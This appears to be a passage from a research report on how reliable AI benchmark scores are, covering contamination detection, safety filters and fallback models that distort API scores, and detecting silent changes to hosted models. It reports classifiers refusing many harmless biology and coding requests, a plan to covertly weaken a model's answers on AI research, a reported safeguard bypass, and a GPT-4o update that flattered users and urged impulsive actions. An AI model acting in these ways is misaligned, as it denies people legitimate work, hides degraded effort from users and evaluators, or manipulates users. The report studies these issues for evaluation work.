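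More elaborate methods compare the suspect questions with a reference set that the model is known not to have seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three leading detection methods on 25 open models and found that they were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). One method, LLM Dataset Inference, was right in 28 of 32 cases when the reference text came from the same source as the suspect text. But it wrongly reported that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on the benchmarks MMLU and DROP, probably because the suspect and reference questions differed in style or difficulty and the method counted that difference as evidence of training. It also failed to detect a set of medical exam questions that seven specialised models had trained on.

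A negative result is hard to interpret for another reason. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out that "no evidence of contamination" can mean a clean benchmark or a weak audit. They derive a rough formula for the smallest leak that an audit can find. Let e be the gap between the average detector scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations, and m the number of questions. For an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate, the leaked share must be at least about

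α = 2.486/(e√m).

For GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions and an e of 0.5, the smallest detectable leak, α, is 0.35 of the benchmark, or about 70 questions, so the audit would probably miss a leak of 30. This is only a guide, because Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small samples. When they trained a small model on leaked questions, verbatim copies left a stronger trace than paraphrases. If paraphrasing halved e, the smallest detectable leak would double to 71% of the benchmark.

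### Outputs only

A tester with ordinary API access can ask the model to recite the test. If it succeeds, that is strong evidence that it has seen the test before, provided the prompt did not give the answer away. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which some models recreated a benchmark's questions from its name alone. Failure to recite is much weaker evidence that the model has not seen the test, because it may have learned from a question, or from a paraphrase of it, without being able to repeat it.

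Lau and colleagues give the model the beginning of a document and check whether it predicts the next token correctly, then repeat the test with three similar documents from the same dataset placed in front. The extra documents usually help the model predict unfamiliar text, but with memorised text they tend to make some correct predictions wrong. On the eleven open models, this method separated seen from unseen datasets with a score of 0.952, almost as good as the best method that uses probabilities.

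The method worked much less well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token only about 1% of the time. Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models did continue the text, but datasets they had probably seen scored close to new ones from 2026. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models predict familiar kinds of text so well that extra context changes few of their answers. The method therefore has trouble distinguishing memorized text from new text of the kinds that models predict best.

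### LeakScale: giving the answers to one half

*LeakScale* (Singh, September 2026) controls which answers a model sees and measures the change in its score, instead of trying to detect whether the model has already seen the test.

1. **Write tasks whose answers cannot be worked out.** Each task describes a small program with one value missing, for example a function that adds up all numbers above some threshold. It shows four possible values and a meaningless key. A private list says which value belongs to which key, and nothing in the task hints at it, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess.
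2. **Check every answer by running it.** Singh inserted all four values into the program and ran each version on hidden data. A task stayed in the set only if one value gave the right output every time and each wrong value failed on at least a quarter of the data.
3. **Train two complementary adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a model whose own weights stay fixed. Adapter A learned the answers for half of the task families, and adapter B learned those for the other half. The rest of their training material was the same. (A family is one task in three wordings.)
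4. **Test both adapters on everything.** Each family has one adapter that saw its answer and one that did not.
5. **Subtract within each family.** If Ȳ is the average accuracy on family f, the effect is the mean over all families of Ȳ(seen, f) − Ȳ(unseen, f). Because both terms come from the same tasks, the seen tasks cannot have been easier.

Singh ran this experiment with two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, on 1,024 families of SQL database queries and 1,024 families of Python functions. The original models and the adapters produced 589,824 answers in total, with 16 attempts per wording.

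| Model and tasks | Unseen | Seen | Effect (points) | Effect after paraphrase | Effect after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

Gemma 4 31B scores 35.67% on SQL with exposure to the test and 25.01% without it, a difference of 10.66 points. Guessing among four options would also score about 25%, so exposure accounts for all of the model's score above chance. All twelve exposure effects are positive, and their 95% confidence intervals exclude zero.

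The gains also persisted when the text changed. Singh reworded the task in the paraphrased version and changed the names of the database's tables and columns, or of the Python data fields, in the renamed version. But the key stayed the same in all three versions, and the adapters had learned the link between key and answer. The result shows that a memorised fact can still be useful when the text around it changes. It is weaker evidence about real benchmark questions, which have no key to recognise.

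The effect sizes depend on the design. Late in training, Singh showed each adapter every answer in two formats, 32 times each. Singh then applied the adapters at 28% to 44% of full strength. For Gemma on SQL, Singh also used a high temperature of 1.8, which makes the model's output more random. Singh trained only one adapter for each half, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

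None of this evidence shows how much to subtract from a closed model's published score. Even within the experiment, the effect varied by a factor of three, and exposure helped Gemma more on SQL but Mistral more on Python. A strong model can also solve many ordinary benchmark questions without having seen them, and exposure can't raise its score on those.

Developers sometimes estimate the effect by removing suspect questions and recalculating the score. *Section 6*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's SWE-bench gains held up however strictly Anthropic filtered out problems the model might have memorised. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve concerns about contamination. The SWE-bench result is useful evidence against a large effect, but it depends on how well the detector identifies suspect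 questions.

### When memory helps with new questions

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 34 to 344 million parameters (individual weights) from scratch, adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, to the training data. With up to ten copies, scores stayed near those of models that had not seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped towards the maximum.

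Even a single copy of the test in the training data let almost all the models predict the test's text better than the estimated limit for training on clean data with unlimited computing power. A detector could therefore have correctly detected that these models had seen the test while the effect on their scores was close to zero.

Unlike in LeakScale, the gains vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased the problems or changed the numbers, and even heavily contaminated models solved practically none. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. A model has to reproduce a memorised solution token by token, and one random departure can ruin it, whereas LeakScale's models only had to pick one of four values. The models in Schaeffer's MATH experiment were also too small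 to solve such problems without memory, so they had little ability to adapt a remembered solution.

Larger models can gain more from what they have seen. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Exact copies raised its score from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the other half, which it had not seen. Reworded duplicates raised the scores by about as much. Olmo 3 did not improve on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but it scored close to chance there with or without the training, so this is weak evidence that it had become good at MuSR and little else. Training on reworded duplicates from MBPP, a programming benchmark, also raised the score on a different programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks like ordinary learning.

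The researchers then tested a more realistic rate of duplicates. In Olmo 3's data, about 4 in every 10,000 training texts were duplicates of a given MBPP problem (about 40% of the closest 0.1%). Training three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on reworded duplicates at that rate per question left their scores on unseen MuSR questions 10 to 11 points higher than training without duplicates. The rate may still be too high for MuSR, because Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of it and the added duplicates made up 5% of the experiment's training examples. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

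If a model's score falls sharply when a benchmark is reworded, and the new questions are no harder, this suggests that the model had memorised text from the original. However, a stable score does not rule out that the model did well because it was trained on similar questions.

### Fresh and private questions

The simplest way to keep a question out of the training data is to write it after training ends. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add new questions for this reason. The training data of Claude Fable 5.1 runs to June 2026, so a problem first published in July could not have been in it. The next model may have been trained on that problem, though, and some developers do not publish a cutoff date. Replacing the questions also changes q, so a score may rise only because the new questions are easier. A new question can also be an old exercise reworded, as the MBPP duplicates show.

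A private test keeps the same questions but restricts who sees them. SWE-bench Pro holds back 858 of its 1,865 tasks, according to devtake, a technology site. If its owners had divided the tasks at random, a higher score on the public part than on the private part would suggest contamination. But equal scores would not rule out contamination. After training on exact copies of half of MuSR, Olmo 3 scored only 0.6 points higher on that half than on the other, though its scores on both halves had risen by more than 21 points.

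Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. Users found many of Terminal-Bench's faulty tasks because they could read them, and a private benchmark with the same faults might keep them for years. OpenAI recommends privately written tests such as GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, but acknowledges that they take a lot of resources. For public benchmarks, it recommends password protection and canary strings, unique markers that let developers find the test in their training data and remove it. Canary strings work only if developers filter for them and people who copy the questions leave them in.

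Running a private test on a hosted model means sending the questions to the provider's computers, where the provider could store them or train on them. The provider may promise not to, but the evaluator would struggle to detect a breach with the methods available. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, has refused to send private questions to an API. With downloaded weights, an evaluator can run the test on its own computers without sending the questions to the provider.

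## What do API tests measure when safeguards block or reroute requests?

Anyone who tests a model through a hosted API relies on that model to answer the questions. Since June 2026, safety filters on Anthropic's strongest public models have sometimes blocked questions or passed them to a weaker model. When that happens, the score depends on how the evaluator counts those questions.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic, the two have the same weights (w) but different safeguards (s). Anthropic gave a small group of vetted partners access to Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, and made Fable 5 generally available with extra safeguards.

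The extra safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests for certain topics. At launch these included cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. If a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. API customers got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback, a second model that takes over blocked requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the Claude Code scaffold also switched models automatically, but recorded the switch in a separate log entry. Evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done which task.

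Anthropic knew that the filters would block many harmless requests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that requiring requests to look clearly safe lets fewer harmful ones through. At launch, the filter blocked almost all biology requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that useful and harmful work in this field can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, but building a precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so it released the model with a crude one.

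### What a tester can see

According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's current developer documentation, a blocked API request returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". If a fallback model answers, the response names that model, marks the point where it took over, and lists every attempt in the usage record. A tester who checks these details can therefore tell which model answered each question.

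Testers can easily miss some of the switches, though. After one fallback, the API can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. No model declined those requests, so the responses carry no takeover marker, and the tester has to check the usage record. A block can also come partway through an answer. If the API is streaming the answer, the second model continues from what the first has written, so the answer contains text from both. Otherwise the second model starts from the beginning.

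The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. On an agent benchmark, a file the agent opens can therefore trigger a block even if the task description is harmless.

The response gives a category and a short explanation, but it doesn't show how close the request came to getting through or, most importantly, what Fable 5 would have answered.

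Evaluation software can also make refusals look like wrong answers. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, by default passes a refusal on for scoring like any other output, and it typically gets zero. Testers can have Inspect report an error instead. Inspect also records which model served each response. UK AISI states that the API does not report the refusal category once a fallback has answered, but Anthropic's documentation shows the category in the marker that indicates a fallback took over. Testers who want to know which filter lowered a model's score can check the raw responses.

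### Three ways to score a refusal

Let *r* be the share of questions the filter blocks, *a* the accuracy of Fable 5 on the questions it answers, and *b* the accuracy of the fallback model on the blocked questions. Evaluators used three scoring rules, each of which estimates a different quantity.

| Scoring rule | Score | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Count the fallback's answers | (1 − r)a + rb | Delivered performance for someone with fallback switched on, as in Anthropic's apps |
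| Count refusals as failures | (1 − r)a | Delivered performance for an API customer without fallback |
| Score only answered questions | a | Performance of Fable 5 on the questions that the filter lets through |

Without the filter, Fable 5 would score (1 − r)a + rc, where r is the fraction of questions blocked, a is its accuracy on the questions that get through, and c is its accuracy on the blocked ones. No test of the public service can measure c.

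The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated Fable 5 before its release and included the fallback model's answers in the scores. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9. Opus 4.8, the fallback, answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many disciplines, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, with fallback on 9% of tasks. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on those tasks as on the whole exam, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 got about 54% of the remaining questions right. The fallback would then have changed the result very little.

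The filter blocked far more of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and that some science tasks triggered the cybersecurity or biology filters. The evaluators first compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Using the same tasks for every model matters here because the tasks left after filtering may be easier or harder than the full test.

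Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks it took over. Overall, Fable 5 with fallback passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. The Fable 5 figures are slightly inconsistent, since a 35% share of takeovers would give an overall rate of about 21%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and takeovers differently.

### From 93% to 56% on the same benchmark

Vals AI, which runs benchmarks in law, finance, coding and other fields, scored Fable 5 under two rules for handling refusals. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a high refusal rate, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions, so Vals AI used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals as failures instead lowered the overall Vals Index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered the GPQA Diamond score from 93.18% (second place) to 55.56% (94th place).

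If both GPQA Diamond scores come from the same runs, they put limits on everything else:

1. The difference, 37.6% of the questions, is the share that the filter blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The refusal rate r must be at least that high.
2. Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% correctly, so r cannot be more than 44.4%.
3. The accuracy of Fable 5 on the questions it answered is 55.56%/(1 − r), which lies between 89% and 100%.
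4. Without the filter, its score could be anywhere from 55.56%, if it would have failed every blocked question, to 55.56% + r, if it would have got them all right. That upper limit is between 93.2% and 100%.

Neither Vals AI's page on the model nor *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports the refusal rate for GPQA Diamond, but the subject mix gives an idea of what the filter blocked. Biology makes up only 10% of the benchmark and chemistry 47%. If the filter blocked all the biology questions and none of the physics questions, it must also have blocked roughly 59% to 73% of the chemistry questions.

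The bottom of the range in step 4 is implausible because Opus 4.8, the fallback model, got at least 85% of the blocked questions right, and Fable 5 is the stronger model. Anthropic reports 94.1% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 without the filter, but outsiders could not check that figure because they had no general access to Mythos 5. The argument from the weaker model fails where it would matter most, on dangerous tasks that Opus 4.8 cannot do, because its wrong answers don't show whether Fable 5 could have done them.

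Anthropic can measure the filter's effect directly because it can test the same weights with and without the filter. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5, which runs without the filter, scored 88.0%, and Fable 5, which runs with it, scored 84.3%. Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts. If the filter didn't affect the other attempts, the success rate in those 20.9% was about 18 points lower than it would have been without the filter. The filter lowered scores by half a point or less on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic gave no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, in which an agent recreates a program from its compiled file, because the cybersecurity filter blocks the task.

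### Limits that users could not see

All these calculations depend on knowing which requests the filter blocked. Anthropic at first planned to hide its safeguards on requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which said these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic listed three possible methods: altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal calculation in a chosen direction), and fine-tuning a small number of weights. It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

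Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would stop those most willing to break the ban.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports strong objections to the hidden limits from researchers who build open models and from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Anthropic apologised within about a day and made the limits visible. By 11 June, its revised system card described an ordinary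 fallback to an Opus model. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

For an evaluator, hidden weakening is much worse than a refusal. The evaluator can see which questions were refused, so the unfiltered score is uncertain by no more than the refusal rate. When the weakening is hidden, the evaluator can't tell a weakened answer from a genuine mistake. If a model gets 60% on a test and any wrong answer might be a weakened one, its score without the limits could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. Two of the methods would also have changed the model's calculation or its weights, so the evaluator would have been measuring an altered model under the original name.

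The limits, at 0.03% of traffic, would hardly have affected a general benchmark, but they could have affected most of a test of AI research. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the later model scored 35.03% on the RSI Index, a set of five tasks in which a model does AI research by itself. If the limits had stayed hidden, nobody outside Anthropic could have told whether such a score reflected weak ability or Anthropic's deliberate limits. Tests like this help outsiders judge how much AI could speed up its own development, the risk Anthropic gave as its reason for the limits.

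People would also have doubted answers that the limits did not affect. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, argues that if people suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd, this does more harm than openly switching models ten times as often would.

### Private tests and data retention

To use Fable 5, every customer had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider when it tests with its private puzzles. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize therefore declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, but offered to post results if it could test without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld private questions.

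Anthropic's defences include reviewing past use for patterns of misuse, which is hard without records. But a test owner who accepts retention risks the questions ending up in training data. If the owner refuses, a new model may go untested on some of the questions it is least likely to have seen.

ARC Prize continued to work with Anthropic after the dispute. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported verified scores for that model, including 90.4% on the semi-private version of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Fable 5 may also have received a score on an ARC benchmark by then, judging by the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

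### Scores after the filter changed

On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The US government had restricted foreign access to them after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass some of the safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

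Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that when the company reran its own benchmarks, Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in observability tasks, which involve finding faults from the records that running software produces. The score on those tasks fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score on integration tasks fell by only 2 points. On APEX-Agents, a test of professional office work, Fable 5 solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 before.

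Mercor says the new release seems to struggle with diagnosis, but it is more likely that Opus 4.8 was doing much of the diagnosis. Anthropic had announced a stricter filter for debugging, and the office tasks were unaffected. A count of fallbacks for each task would show whether this is right, but Mercor doesn't give one.

In August Anthropic changed the filter again, this time loosening it. It rewrote the biology classifier's rules and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Questions about lab results or symptoms became much more likely to get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, which by then was Opus 5. A blended score from June therefore described a combination of filter and fallback model that users could no longer get. Anthropic announced these changes, but a provider can also change a service without telling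 anyone.

For Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Vals AI published the scores and the number of tasks in which a fallback had helped. With that number, anyone can calculate the third score and the bounds on performance without the filter.

| Fable 5.1 on | Tasks with fallback | Fallback's answers counted | Fallback tasks count as failures | Only tasks without fallback | Possible score without the filter |
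|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% | 79.0% to 87.6% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% | 10.7% to 85.1% |

The last two columns follow from Vals AI's figures. On SRE Bench, 10.7% of 262 tasks is 28 successes, and Fable 5.1 worked alone on 67 tasks, so its success rate on those was 41.8%. If it had also solved the other 195, it would have scored 85.1%. The Terminal-Bench score is still a useful measure of the model because the range is under 9 points wide. The SRE Bench score is almost no help in estimating what the model could do without the filter, though it does measure what a customer would get.

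LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* praises the model's statistical and biological reasoning but still reports refusals on both dangerous and harmless tasks. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands. Without a fallback, that work is lost. Security work may have become easier, since *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), a test of web programming tasks, found that Fable 5.1 "does security work now".

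The latest version, Fable 5.2, still has these filters. Anthropic currently sends blocked biology, chemistry and frontier AI requests to Opus 5 and blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. It blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning with no fallback. A blended score for Fable 5.2 can therefore include answers from three models.

Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* ranks Fable 5.2 first on the Vals Index as of 16 November, at 71.31%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 70.85% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.45%. The ranking does not include refusal figures, and Vals AI's *Methodology* contains no general rule for scoring refusals. For Fable 5.1, counting fallback tasks as failures lowered its index score by 1.02 points. The same reduction would put Fable 5.2 at 70.29%, behind Gemini 4 Carbon.

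## Does the same model name mean the same system on another day or from another provider?

If a provider changes its system without telling anyone, a score from March may be a poor guide to what customers get in May. Any company can host an open-weight model, so several different systems may have the same name on the same day.

### What a model name refers to

Programmers can reliably identify an exact version of a file by its hash, a short string computed from the file's whole contents. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, so an auditor can publish a program's hash to show which version the audit covered.

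*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) defines a hosted model's name as a stable reference if it leads to the same configuration every time someone uses it within a given context. The configuration is everything that could materially affect the behaviour under test, including both the weights (w) and the serving configuration (s). The context is a period, a region, a group of users or some combination of these. For example, a name can be stable for a week but not for a year, or for American customers but not for European ones.

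Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim unbound when people rely on it outside the context in which the model's name is stable. The claim may have been true of the system the evaluator tested, but nobody can now find out which system that was. Suppose one laboratory reports that a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, and another repeats the test two months later and gets 70%. The first result may have been wrong, or the laboratories may have used different methods. If the name is unstable, the provider may also have changed the system, and the second laboratory cannot check whether it did.

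OpenAI's system_fingerprint is the most detailed identifier that any provider offers. It is a code returned with each response that identifies the backend configuration used. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes under six model names, four of them dated snapshots. They always sent the same prompt from the same account, in batches of 100 requests, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed, so any variation in the codes came from OpenAI's side.

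| Model name | Share of responses with the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The fingerprint seems to depend partly on the model and partly on the infrastructure that runs it. The undated name gpt-4o shares 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the name points to that snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots share none with any other name.

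A new fingerprint shows that the backend changed, but the model may behave exactly as it did before. A provider might move a model to other machines or update its software without materially changing the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis count a name as unstable only if the configurations differ materially, but their survey compares fingerprints, not answers. The survey is good evidence that the fingerprint cannot serve as a version number, and OpenAI has in any case marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API. Finding out whether the model's behaviour changed requires measuring that behaviour.

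### Detecting a change from token probabilities

Rerunning a benchmark every day to look for changes is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's own method uses the token probabilities that some APIs return. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking one endpoint (a model as served by one provider) every hour costs about 14 cents a year.

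1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates.
2. Repeat this several times, because the numbers fluctuate slightly between identical requests.
3. Collect another set of responses later, and average each token's log probability within each set.
4. Compute S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens.
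5. Shuffle all the responses into two random groups and compute S again, many times over. If random groups rarely give an S as large as the real one, the system has probably changed.

A single-letter prompt is enough because further training or coarser rounding usually changes nearly all of a model's weights, which shifts its probabilities on almost any prompt. Most of these shifts are hard to detect from ordinary text output. If the most likely token's probability falls from 60% to 58%, a tester who sees only the chosen tokens needs thousands of them to notice.

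Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Some alterations were drastic and others tiny, such as one step of fine-tuning on one conversation. They measured how often the method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where guessing would give 50%. The method achieved 91.5%, compared with 87.8% for one that asks 100 algebra questions and would cost $332 a year. Even one step of ordinary fine-tuning was usually detectable. Fine-tuning through small adapters was much harder to detect because it changes the weights far less.

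The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities.

### Detecting a change from text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have nearly equal probability.

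The softmax formula shows why they work. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and the gap between their scores is d, the leader's probability at temperature T is

1/(1 + exp(−d/T)).

When the tokens are tied, d is zero and each appears half the time. Suppose a slight change to the weights raises d to 0.05. At temperature 1, the more likely token's probability rises only to 51%, and a tester would need more than 10,000 samples to detect that reliably. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and a few samples are enough to detect the change. A prompt with one clear favourite is useless here, because at low temperature that token appears nearly every time both before and after the change.

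Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and small fluctuations in the calculation make near-ties behave like ties. To find prompts that produce near-ties, the researchers send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce different answers. They find at least one such prompt for about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. They then record 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and each later check needs only three answers per prompt.

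In tests on altered open models, this method ranked changed models above unchanged ones about 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest alternative that uses only text reached 88% and cost $67 a year.

### What the monitors found

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues used the token-probability method to check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They counted 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which they followed from June to December.

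That gives some support to the objection to the fingerprint survey. The August 2024 snapshot had 129 fingerprints in the spring of 2026, but it had shown no detectable jump in behaviour during the second half of 2025. But the two periods do not overlap, and the alarm was deliberately hard to trigger, since S had to rise at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. If an endpoint rotates constantly among slightly different backends, the rotation counts as normal variation under a rule like this and does not trigger the alarm.

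The text-only method checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model. Anyone who kept using the old name without reading the changelog was unknowingly testing the new model.

Most of the other suspected changes are unconfirmed. The token-probability study reports that xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The methods cannot show whether a provider has altered the weights, the system prompt or the hardware.

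### Two changes that reached users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April.

The model kept the name GPT-4o throughout the episode. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that users could not tell which version they were talking to, and researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still held. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. Because ChatGPT ran a custom version of the model, the episode is a reason not to rely on product names to identify a version, but it is not direct evidence that dated API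 snapshots change.

OpenAI made that change on purpose, even if it misjudged the effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes changes that nobody intended:

- **Misrouting.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. A routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
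- **Corrupted output.** A faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- **A compiler bug.** Software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's TPU chips sometimes made the likeliest token drop out of consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% through Google's Vertex AI. A customer's exposure also depended on chance, because follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to go to the same wrong server. If two evaluators had run the same agent benchmark on the same day, one could have encountered the fault repeatedly and the other not at all.

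Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. An average can easily hide such a fault. If misrouted requests scored 10 points lower, a 0.8% share would reduce the overall score by 0.08 points, and even a 16% share would reduce it by only 1.6. Single runs of SWE-bench Verified often differ by more than that. Users started complaining in early August, but until late in the month Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

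### Do two providers serve the same model?

A tester who suspects that a closed model has changed can only compare its current outputs with its earlier ones. If the model is open-weight, the tester can run the published weights and use their outputs as a better reference. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test.

1. **Choose the prompts and settings.** In their main experiment, the model continues 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles at temperature 1, for up to 50 tokens each.
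2. **Sample from both systems.** Ten responses per prompt are enough to start with.
3. **Measure similarity.** Line up two responses to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token or character.
4. **Compute a distance.** Add the average similarity between two reference responses to the average similarity between two API responses, then subtract twice the average similarity between one response of each kind.
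5. **Compare the distance with chance.** Draw two sets of responses from the reference model, compute the distance between them, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of these distances are as large as the real one, conclude that the systems differ.

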